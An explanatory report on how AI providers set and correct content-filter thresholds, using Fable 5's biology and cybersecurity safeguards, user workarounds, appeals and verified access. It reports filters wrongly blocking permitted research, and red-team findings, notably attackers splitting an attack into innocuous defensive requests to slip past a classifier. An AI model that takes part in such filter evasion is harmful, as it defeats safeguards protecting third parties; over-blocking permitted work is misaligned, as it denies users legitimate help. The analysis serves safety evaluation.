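Biologists had the same problem with simpler questions. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 diverted questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter fired on practically the first message of new Claude Code sessions. The diversion probably made little difference to a student revising for an exam, since Opus 4.8 can explain mitochondria well. It affected the researcher more, because every session fell back to the weaker model before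 the real work began. Clinicians were probably somewhere in between, since about half of the probe's medical questions were blocked.

Loosening a filter doesn't help everyone equally. The August update cut biology blocks by about 85% but kept the restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Suppose specialists in those two fields had sent 10 of every 100 blocked requests. If all 10 stayed blocked while the total fell to 15, the specialists' share of blocked requests would rise from 10% to two thirds. They would be no worse off, but fewer people would be complaining alongside them.

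### What each mistake costs the provider

The company that sets the threshold doesn't bear all the harm from either mistake. A wrong block hurts the company only if the user complains, asks for a refund or leaves. A missed harm can bring a scandal, a lawsuit or government action.

Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 is the clearest example. CyberScoop reported that the Trump administration was alarmed that researchers had bypassed the safeguards within days, and that it concluded foreign adversaries could do the same. The suspension therefore followed a demonstration rather than an attack. By Anthropic's account, the bypass that Amazon reported got no further than the safety margin. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Wrongly blocking biology students could not have had a comparable effect, however many were blocked.

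A provider that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to set the threshold too low. Suppose a wrong block costs the user $10 in lost time but costs the provider only 50 cents in expected lost business, and a miss costs $990. The cost rule gives a threshold of 1% if the provider counts the user's loss, but about 0.05% if it counts only its own. At the lower threshold, the filter would block requests that are 20 times less likely to be harmful.

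But the same reasoning can make a provider too lenient. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so it has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost others far more. It also pays nothing for harm that nobody traces back to it, such as a fraud letter written with its chatbot. Providers therefore have the strongest reason to prevent misses that would make the news, which aren't always the most harmful.

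Competition discourages excessive caution. Some of Fable 5's users were already looking for alternatives, and Anthropic has loosened its filters repeatedly. After the changes in August and September, Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

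Anthropic points out that precise classifiers also take time to tune, so losing customers may not be the whole explanation. July's stricter cybersecurity classifier shows that government pressure can outweigh customers' complaints.

Competition probably protects some users better than others. A biotechnology company can threaten to cancel a large contract, and a programmer can switch models within minutes. But when a social network's filter removes a post because it contains the word "gay", the filter's customer is usually the network, not the person who wrote the post. Hartmann and colleagues were surprised that commercial filters still had faults that researchers had described years earlier. One plausible reason is that the people affected have little bargaining power, although these faults may also be harder to fix than an overly broad biology policy.

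### Costs to people outside the conversation

Blocking a harmless request and missing a harmful one can both hurt people who have never used the AI system. If a filter stops a security researcher from finding a flaw, everyone who runs the affected software stays exposed for longer. If it misses an attacker's request, the same people may be attacked. When a leak-prevention filter misses a medical record or password, the person it belongs to is often neither the user nor the customer.

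*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports on a letter in which roughly 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse its restrictions. They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese competitor, Zhipu AI, filled the gap. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* describes the underlying dilemma that the same tools help attackers and defenders.

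The letter was about losing the model altogether, so its argument applies less strongly to a filter. A defender whose request goes to Opus 4.8 still gets help, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites security and biomedical organisations to apply for the version with fewer safeguards.

These harms are almost impossible to see in a provider's records. A hospital with unpatched software won't know that a filter blocked the person who would have found the flaw, so it can't complain or switch providers. People also won't know that a strict filter kept their personal information private. An operator who sets a threshold from complaints and cancellations alone will overlook both groups.

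## Measuring how users work around filters

Someone whose legitimate request is blocked can reword it, resend it, give up or take the work elsewhere. They may switch to another company's chatbot, a personal account that their employer doesn't monitor, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a filter. An operator can see retries and abandoned sessions in its logs, but usually can't see where people went.

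In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes going through most of this sequence. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product, and it found a flaw before a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer looked at Anthropic's verified-access scheme, but objected to waiting several days, showing an identity document and giving up exemptions from data retention. They fixed the flaw with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU. One angry post isn't evidence of how common this is, but here the block delayed the engineer and doesn't seem to have protected anyone.

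### Why people stop cooperating

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks of complying, both for themselves and for the organisation, and will put up with only so much effort. Once the rules use up this "budget", compliance falls. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the idea, adds that the burden accumulates over tasks and that perceived effort matters more than the effort an outsider would measure.

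If this is right, the tenth wrong block in a week does more damage than the first, and someone already fed up with passwords and slow approvals will leave sooner. The number of wrong blocks each person gets would then be a better warning sign than the average false-positive rate. A company that wants a very strict filter for customer records might also benefit from loosening its other rules.

Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, found employees working around security measures in 118 interviews at a multinational company. The measures had blocked the main task of 53 employees, and 43 had worked outside the rules. One used an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted the file. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, so carelessness doesn't explain much of this behaviour. The participants were volunteers, and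 the interviewers didn't press them to admit to breaking rules, so the true numbers could be higher.

The comparison between employees and chatbot users is weakest for the general public. An employee shares some of the employer's interests, may face discipline and can't easily change jobs. Someone using a public chatbot has no obligation to its operator and can switch to another within a minute, so they may tolerate almost no wrong blocks. An operator also can't work out from 17 interviews how many wrong blocks are too many.

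Research on alarms supports a similar prediction. Designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds very low to avoid missing a danger, so most alarms are false, and people start responding slowly or not at all. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the "cry wolf phenomenon". *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* found this effect in drivers, who moved over more slowly for an approaching emergency vehicle if an earlier warning had been false. Drivers who had received two false alarms did no worse than those who had received one, which suggests that the first false alarm may account for most of the effect.

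More false alarms don't always make people less likely to comply. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites two simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In another, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system coped better when it missed a hazard.

These findings apply best to filters that only warn, since a user can ignore a warning but not a block. Even then, someone who has asked a harmless question knows at once that the warning is false, while a driver can't immediately tell whether an alarm is. The operator's own reviewers may be the people most likely to suffer from alarm fatigue. When precision is low, most of what they see is harmless, and they could easily start approving everything.

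People can also trust an alarm's silence too much. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats this as a separate behaviour called reliance. Employees might stop checking their own text for confidential details because they expect the filter to catch any they missed.

### What chatbot users do after a refusal

The effect of refusals on users is hard to measure because people who get refusals tend to ask different questions from people who don't. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, dealt with this by using the randomness in models' answers. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message in each case, after adjusting for the prompt's content and how risky a moderation filter rated it.

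The study covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Of 19 combinations of model and conversation pool, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted gap was only 3 points and could have been zero. An operator who compared sessions with and without refusals but made no adjustment would have overstated the effect about sevenfold.

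Users who continue a conversation after a refusal may still be dissatisfied. A language model classified 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Excluding empty messages, 58% were retries or rewordings of the request, and another 20% were attempts to get around the refusal. Only 6.5% of messages sent after an ordinary answer were classified as workaround attempts.

Kireyev studied refusals by the models themselves, on prompts with at least a slight moderation score, so many of the refusals were probably justified. The users were largely enthusiasts and testers, and the newest conversations date from mid-2025. The logs also end when the user leaves, so a person who gave up looks the same as one who opened another chatbot.

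If an input filter always makes the same decision about the same text, an operator can't use that method, but could instead compare requests that score just above the filter's threshold with those that score just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that the filter blocks one of them.

Other studies examine what people think of refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that users generally prefer refusals that give an explanation and an alternative. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) draws on interviews with people about refusals in conversations about mental health. Some felt insulted or watched when the model misread their intentions. One was discussing how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated this as a request for medical advice. Another wanted the model to ask what they meant before refusing. These interviews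 help explain why people leave but don't measure how many do.

Data on people who leave can mislead too. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress. That figure doesn't show how many customers met the same failure and stayed.

### Why developers override secret scanners

Some filters let users override them, which leaves a much clearer record. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) studies a year of logs from an unnamed large software company. The company's scanner blocks uploads of code that seems to contain a password or key, but developers can override the block.

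| What the developer did | Share of about 142,000 warnings |
|---|---|
| Removed the flagged text | 26.2% |
| Abandoned the upload | 22.4% |
| Overrode the warning once | 44.2% |
| Suppressed the warning permanently | 7.2% |

Developers therefore overrode 51.4% of warnings. To find out why, the team surveyed people who had done so in the previous week, and 113 of 451 replied. Fifty of them (44%) said the flagged text wasn't a credential, but 41 (36%) said it was. Of these 41, 16 had already removed it, 9 intended to, and 16 had no plans to. The remaining respondents said that the text had already been in the code or gave an answer in their own words.

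Developers who left a real secret in place mostly said it wasn't used in a live product or didn't protect anything valuable, but the researchers warn that even a low-value secret can give an attacker a way in. Developers who planned to remove the secret later mentioned deadlines, technical difficulty and not knowing where else to keep it. Only a few people answered these follow-up questions.

Rahman and colleagues report that developers considered 50% of the warnings they overrode to be false. That figure includes seven cases in which the secret was already in the code. The scanner's precision over all warnings was probably higher, since developers who removed the flagged text presumably often did so because it was a real secret.

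A more precise scanner might eliminate up to about half of the overrides, but it wouldn't help a developer who has a real secret in the code and an urgent deadline. Developers needed an average of 6.6 upload attempts to remove a secret and 2.6 to override a warning once. This difference is consistent with the compliance budget model, though a few extreme cases probably inflate the averages.

Among developers who received at least one warning, 20% accounted for 85% of the potential secrets that overrides let through. These developers may have been less careful than their colleagues, or may have worked on code with many harmless strings that look like keys.

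*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) repeats an older warning that many false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. That didn't happen at the company, which ran the scanner on nearly every upload. Developers still removed the flagged text or abandoned the upload almost half the time, and later scans also detected what they had overridden.

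### Unapproved AI at work

Surveys consistently find that many employees use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, but they provide much less evidence on whether filters are the reason. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans, 59% used unapproved tools, according to MarketingProfs' *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees*, but 57% said their manager knew about and supported this.

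Many of the other figures come from companies with something to sell. IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by BlackFog, a security company. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) adds that 60% were willing to accept security risks to work faster or meet a deadline. That is a stated attitude, and people may be more or less cautious when they have a real contract to paste into an AI tool.

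Harmonic Security, another security company, looked at actual behaviour in nearly two million minutes of AI sessions. In a press release reproduced in BriefGlance's *The Invisible AI Workforce* (2026), it reported that employees used personal accounts for work tasks "64.5% of the time". This could mean either that 64.5% of AI work happened on personal accounts or that 64.5% of personal-account use was for work. Session data also don't record why somebody chose an account.

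Filters often can't be the reason employees use their own AI tools, because the employer provides nothing to filter. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees in which 76% used tools they had found themselves, and 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, while employees at over 90% used personal tools. So in more than half of the companies where people used personal tools, there was no official subscription to avoid. Habit is another reason. In research by Microsoft, which sells workplace AI, 41% of employees said they used unapproved tools because they were familiar with them from private life.

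Bans give some idea of how people respond to severe restrictions. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some whose employers banned generative AI used it secretly to keep the productivity gain. Another participant, whose employer allowed certain models, described their work vaguely for fear of new restrictions. AI is unusually valuable to this group and a ban is much harsher than a filter, so most employees would probably react less strongly to a few wrong blocks.

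An employer could isolate the filter's effect by tightening it for randomly chosen teams and comparing their use of other tools with that of the remaining teams. Other influences on tool use, such as price and habit, should be about the same in both groups.

### When a stricter filter protects less

Suppose a leak-prevention filter catches a share r of the leaks it has a chance to catch, and a share w of sensitive work moves to tools that nobody monitors. If leaks are equally common in the work that stays and the work that moves, the share of all leaks caught is

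total protection = r(1 − w)

Here are two hypothetical filters.

| Filter | Recall (r) | Sensitive work that leaves (w) | Total protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90% | 5% | 85.5% |
| Strict | 97% | 20% | 77.6% |

The strict filter has higher recall but stops fewer leaks overall. It would stop more than the moderate filter only if users moved less than about 12% of their sensitive work outside it (1 − 0.855/0.97).

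To replace these invented figures with real ones, an employer can estimate r by labelling samples of flagged and unflagged text. Estimating w is harder because it is a share of sensitive work. A count of users would give the same weight to someone who moves harmless recipe translations to a personal account as to someone who moves high-risk customer contracts. Network records show visits to other AI services, but not what people do on their own phones. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) notes that personal accounts and consumer tools make AI use harder for an organisation to see and audit, so the measured w will usually be too low. The employer also needs to know how much work would have moved to other services without the filter, since the filter didn't cause that loss.

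The formula can overstate protection, because users who move to another tool can create leaks as well as hide them. A contract that would have been safe in the company's own tool may count as leaked once somebody pastes it into a personal account. The formula can also understate protection, because the other tool may have its own filter. If that filter caught half of the leaks, total protection would be nearly equal, at 88.0% for the moderate filter and 87.6% for the strict one.

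### When leaving does little harm

The calculation is very different for a moderation filter on a model that no other model matches. If a frustrated biologist moves to another provider, no protection is lost, because the biologist was never a danger. For this filter, w must therefore be the share of harmful requests that move to other providers, and the loss of protection depends on how much help the requesters get there.

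Suppose other tools can supply only a share c of the harmful help that the filtered model could give. Total protection is then

r(1 − w) + (1 − c)w

If c is 10%, the strict filter in the table provides 95.6% protection and the moderate one 90.0%, even though four times as many harmful requests leave the strict filter. With these numbers, the strict filter provides more protection whenever c is below about 47%.

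This is a good argument for strict filters on abilities that only one model has. It is much weaker for ordinary security work. An open-weight model was good enough for techtipsy's repair, and in Anthropic's tests other models found the same flaws as Claude Fable 5. The argument hardly applies to leak prevention, because a user can give a confidential contract to a weak chatbot as easily as to a strong one.

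The drawback is that a researcher wrongly blocked from the only model that can do the job has no alternative.

### Signals in an operator's own records

An operator can look for workarounds in several places, though each can mislead.

| Signal | What it may mean | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after a block | The user still needs a legitimate answer | Attackers retry too, and some software retries automatically |
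| Abandoned sessions | The user gave up or went elsewhere | People also stop when they have what they need |
| Overrides | The warning was wrong | People override correct warnings when they are in a hurry |
| Traffic to other AI tools | Work has moved | The reason may be price or habit, and personal phones don't show up |

An operator who uses continued conversation as a measure of satisfaction can mistake retries after a refusal for satisfaction. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations that Kireyev studied, refusals seemed to make users 8 points more likely to continue, although the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could have been negative. In 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal, users retried the request or tried to get around the refusal.

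Overrides are more useful when the user has to give a reason. GitHub's scanner lets developers mark a flagged string as a false positive, a test case or something to fix later (GitHub, 2022). GitHub also shows administrators the override rate and false-positive rate for each type of secret. If both are high, the pattern probably needs narrowing. If developers often override a pattern that is rarely wrong, they may need more time or a better place to store passwords. Someone should still check a sample of overrides, because a developer in a hurry may pick whichever reason gets the code through.

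Kirlappos and colleagues warn that managers may take a lack of complaints as a sign that security is working when employees have quietly found their own solutions. A falling number of flags is also ambiguous. Employees may have learned to leave out confidential details, or they may have taken their confidential work somewhere else. To tell the difference, an employer could check whether teams that handle sensitive material still use the approved tool as much as before.

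## Correcting wrong decisions after launch

An operator who finds that a filter makes too many mistakes can let people appeal its decisions, retrain the filter, or loosen it for people who have proved who they are and what they do (verified access).

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | A complaint about one decision | That decision, upheld or reversed | How often reviewers side with people who complain | Mistakes nobody appeals |
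| Retraining | Rewritten rules and newly labelled examples | A new filter for everyone | Changes in both error rates, if the operator tests for both | Harmless requests that the rules still cover |
| Verified access | Proof of identity and work | A looser filter for one person or organisation | Who applies and who gets approved | People who can't apply or don't bother |

### Appeals on social platforms

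Social networks handle far more appeals than AI companies do. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (January 2025) that it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted. It thought that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong.

Wrong removals made up less than 0.2% of all posts, which is a low false-positive rate. But if Meta removed two million items a day, at least 200,000 of them were removed wrongly.

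Meta responded mainly by raising its thresholds. It kept automatic detection for illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and fraud, but for lesser violations it would generally wait for a user's report. It would also require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post. It assigned more staff to appeals and used a language model as a second check on some removals.

Meta reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. A higher threshold for removing posts would produce both changes, but so would an increase in people posting such material. A platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision makes half as many mistakes,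 so the fall in mistakes doesn't show that Meta's systems became better at telling good posts from bad ones. Meta also narrowed its rules on hateful conduct that January, so some posts that had been violations no longer were.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to complain about moderation decisions for free, for at least six months. Platforms can't use software alone to decide these complaints. Somebody who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up, so complaints can reveal false negatives too.

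Platforms must publish how many complaints they receive, how long they typically take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. They must also report the "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, along with the accuracy indicators discussed earlier. The largest platforms must break this down by official EU language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English but badly in Hungarian. A standard template, used for reports from early 2026, should make platforms easier to compare. However, an error rate calculated from appeals can be very misleading.

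### Why an overturn rate isn't a false-positive rate

Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 990,000 are legitimate. Its filter removes 10,000, and 1,500 of those removals are wrong. Of the people whose posts were wrongly removed, 20% (300) appeal, as do 4% (340) of the other 8,500. Reviewers reinstate 270 of the legitimate posts and, by mistake, 17 of the harmful ones.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
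|---|---|---|
| Overturn rate | 287 / 640 appeals | 45% |
| Successful appeals as a share of removals | 287 / 10,000 | 2.9% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 1,500 / 10,000 | 15% |
| False-positive rate | 1,500 / 990,000 | 0.15% |

The 45% is three times the true share of wrong removals, so a critic who quoted it as the filter's error rate would overstate the problem. The platform would understate it by reporting the 2.9%, which is about a fifth of the true share.

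The overturn rate can also change even if the filter stays the same. If people whose posts were rightly removed start appealing as often as everyone else, they file 1,700 appeals instead of 340. With the same error rate, reviewers wrongly reinstate 85 of those posts, and the overturn rate falls to 355/2,000, or about 18%.

Overturn rates are least representative when someone selects which appeals to hear. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that chooses a few dozen cases a year from hundreds of thousands of appeals, overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of the cases it decided in 2023. The board chooses difficult and doubtful cases, so this rate is very weak evidence of how often ordinary removals are wrong.

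Appeals are useful for correcting individual mistakes, but the operator can estimate the false-positive rate only by labeling a random sample that includes removals nobody appealed.

An appeal is less useful to a chatbot user than to someone who posts on a social network, because a post restored after two days may still find readers, while a programmer who needed an answer has found another way by then. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* instead invites users to report wrong blocks through a feedback button, which helps the company narrow its filters but doesn't reverse the block. To find harmful requests that its filters miss, the company has a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit ways around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. The feedback button attracts annoyed users and the programme attracts skilled attackers,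 so neither gives a random sample, and comparing the number of reports would not show which error is more common.

### Rewriting the biology filter

Retraining can fix thousands of similar mistakes at once, including those nobody reported. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5's biology filter is a well-documented example.

The company started with the filter's "constitution", the written rules for what it should block. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still "generally" flagged harmful requests and dual-use research.

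In Anthropic's own testing, the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85% across its products. Users should now get Fable 5's own answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

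Anthropic's August post applies the 85% reduction to all biology-related fallbacks, but its September release of Fable 5.1 applies it to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 60 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were benign, cutting those by 85% would leave 9. With the other 40, the total would be 49, a fall of only 51%. If 95 of the 100 were benign, the total would fall by 81%, and the two descriptions would nearly agree. The second case is more plausible because the launch filter blocked almost all biology.

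Neither version shows how many harmful requests the new filter misses. If the old filter flagged 1,000 requests, 20 of which the policy was meant to stop, and the new one flags 150 of those 1,000, it might still catch all 20 or only 12. Fallbacks drop by 85% either way, but in the second case the new filter misses 40% of the requests the old one correctly blocked. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram also shows the boundary moving to let more through. Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the drop in fallbacks.

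Anthropic could provide much of the missing evidence with fairly little work. Reviewers would need to label only the 850 requests that the old filter blocked and the new one allows, then count those that should have stayed blocked. This count would show whether recall got worse on ordinary traffic, but it wouldn't give the filter's overall recall because it leaves out requests that both versions miss. New attacks would need separate tests.

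Retraining can also make a filter stricter, as it did with the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added in July. An operator under pressure to fix a publicised miss knows exactly what the filter should have caught and can report success within days. The extra false positives are scattered among users who may never complain.

### The cybersecurity changes in Fable 5.1

The September cybersecurity update came with more evidence about misses. In its release, Anthropic describes the 60% reduction discussed earlier both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. The second description is more careful because it specifies who was affected and doesn't imply that every intervention was a mistake.

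The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. The release compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably means the stricter July version, while the system card compares it with Fable 5 at launch and claims only that there are fewer false positives. If the July classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would bring them down to 60. That is 40% below the launch level, because part of the cut would only reverse July's increase.

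Another part came from the policy change described earlier, which lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Anthropic had trained the July classifier to block one way of finding vulnerabilities, so blocking the same request, with the same likely purpose, could be correct in August and a false positive a month later.

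According to Anthropic's system card, the new filter blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's, but still more than the filter on Claude Opus 5. The company tested this on real traffic from two older models, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. The card also mentions a wider safety margin. This is compatible with fewer false positives partly because the card defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the margin.

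The card reports that the filter got the maximum score on Anthropic's own set of harmful requests, which suggests that it misses few plain ones. But with the score already at its maximum, the test can't show whether a later version is better or whether disguised requests get through.

Tests by outsiders are more informative.

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known attacks, and never got a complete working one from Fable 5.1 alone.
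- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful information on two of the dual-use questions.

These results are consistent with those at Fable 5's launch, when The Hacker News (2026) reported that all of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests failed, even with 30 publicly known bypass techniques. Loosening the rules doesn't seem to have let many more harmful requests through. But even with no successes in 100 harmful questions, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%, and the tests cover the model's own refusals as well as the filter.

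Trajectory Labs' partial successes show a limit that retraining may not remove. In ten sessions, the testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational, such as requests for a fix to a flaw and a test of the fix. None of the requests to Fable 5.1 included the target or the overall aim. Four of the sessions produced a working attack, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. A filter that blocked every such request would also block defenders, who routinely ask for fixes and tests.

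### What verified access offers

When a text could come from either an attacker or a defender, the operator can ask who is sending it. Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. OpenAI began piloting its own cybersecurity verification programme in February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Programme | Who it is for | What it unlocks | Main limits |
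|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Organisations, and individuals at the lowest tier | Fewer blocks on security work, and stronger models | Covers an organisation's own code and systems |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Verified life-sciences organisations | Models with looser biology filters, including Claude Mythos | Internal research and development only |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Defenders who pass its identity and trust checks, with a further tier by invitation | Higher-risk security work | No malware, data theft or unauthorised testing |

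Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants provide details about themselves and their organisation for Anthropic to verify, describe their security work, and declare that they meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, or about five more for customers who use the Mythos models through another company's cloud. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government, except those already in Project Glasswing, its earlier programme for defenders.

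Approval comes with conditions. Even at the lowest tier, users have until December 15, 2026 to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys (the long passwords that let software connect to a model). Until then, their keys expire every seven days. A security company that wants to use the model on its customers' systems needs separate approval, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves.

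The life-sciences programme is for people the August update left out. It loosens only the filters on biology. Anthropic enrolled the first participants with the US government, and by November it described both of its programmes as recently expanded.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which users prove who they are and get fewer interruptions in return. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work, giving priority to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Security teams that need a more permissive model can express interest in the invitation-only tier.

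Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires the company to keep customers' data so that it can look for misuse. But under the October rules, organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption within the programme, contrary to techtipsy's complaint. When Anthropic's new storage system is ready, eligible organisations will hold the data themselves, and by default their own staff will do any human review. A freelance security researcher is unlikely to qualify for either arrangement.

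### Should a filter judge the user?

The best argument for verification is that some requests look the same whoever sends them. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come before a repair or an attack. In its account of its cybersecurity filter, Anthropic makes the same point about break-in tests, which differ from attacks in who does the work and with what authorisation. A better classifier can't tell these cases apart if the text doesn't contain that information.

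Bayes' rule shows how much it helps to know the user. Suppose a request to test a network's defences is 20 times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones. If one in 1,000 requests from the general public is harmful, the chance that this one is harmful is about 2%. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified users is harmful, the chance is about 0.02%. An operator who thinks allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one would block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. That operator would therefore block this request from a member of the public but allow the same request from a verified user.

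But a miss may do more harm when the user has a stronger model. If a miss involving a verified user does ten times the harm, the threshold for blocking falls to about 0.1%. The request still gets through, because the chance that it is harmful is only 0.02%. If the vetting is poorer and one verified request in 10,000 is harmful, that chance rises to 0.2% and the filter should block the request. So the case for looser filtering depends on how well the company checks applicants and how well approved users protect their accounts. Attackers have a strong reason to apply under a false name or steal an approved login, which makes the rules about logins and expiring keys easier to justify.

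The privacy objection is strongest for individuals, since an engineer has to give identity documents to a company that may also be storing their prompts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that safety monitoring and potential government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". Anthropic also mentions a milder way of judging users, which is to consider "trust signals" from their accounts. This requires no application, but users can't easily see or correct what the company has inferred about them.

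A wait of seven business days for looser access matters less to a team that does security work every week, because one approval may prevent hundreds of interruptions. The wait is a serious problem for someone who needs help once, during an attack. Companies that might need looser access in an emergency should apply before one happens.

Exclusion is the hardest objection to answer. Individuals can get only the lowest tier, and only on a paid plan. Anthropic may turn down organisations whose identity it can't confirm or whose governments might force them to share access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Each restriction has a sensible reason, but together they favour large, established American companies over, for example, a small hospital abroad that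 may need the help more.

Techtipsy adds that criminals don't need approval, because they can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Like the earlier argument about users who leave, this holds only for work those models can already do.

Verification can also hide ordinary false positives, because an operator that sends everyone who complains to the application form will hear fewer complaints without correcting any errors. Techtipsy wanted to repair a flaw in their own product, and Anthropic's rules allow all users to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own source code. If the filter stopped permitted work, the filter should have been improved, and the engineer shouldn't have needed to show a passport.

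Approval does not always work smoothly either. The Codex customer described earlier was still rerouted after verifying their identity. Anthropic's help page has an entry for approved organisations whose staff are still blocked, and suggests checking whether an administrator has switched on the person's access. Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about whether the cyber programme includes Claude Opus 5.5.

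### A review routine

The operator needs a regular review to find out whether any of these corrections worked. For each flag it should log:

- the versions of the filter, the written rules and the main model
- the score, the threshold and the category
- what the filter did, and which model answered
- whether the trigger was in the user's message or in other text
- whether the user had verified access
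- any appeal or report, and its result

Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including saved memory, search results and files, so some flags would look inexplicable in a log that records only the latest message.

Reviewers could label about 300 randomly chosen flags every month. If the share of wrong flags rises from 20% to 30%, comparing two samples of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Misses are harder to find, so the operator also needs to use the sampling by suspicion described earlier, perhaps every three months and after every major change. Reviewers have to finish labeling before the operator must delete the text, though the operator may be able to keep the labels and scores for longer.

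Some changes shouldn't wait for the monthly review.

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The classifier or its threshold | Run both versions on the same traffic and label the requests they treat differently |
| The written rules | Relabel the affected items before testing, because the right answers have changed |
| The main model or the fallback model | Measure again what a wrong block costs and what a miss could do |
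| The text the filter reads, such as new data sources | Test whole sessions as well as single messages |
| The languages or customers served | Measure error rates for the new group |

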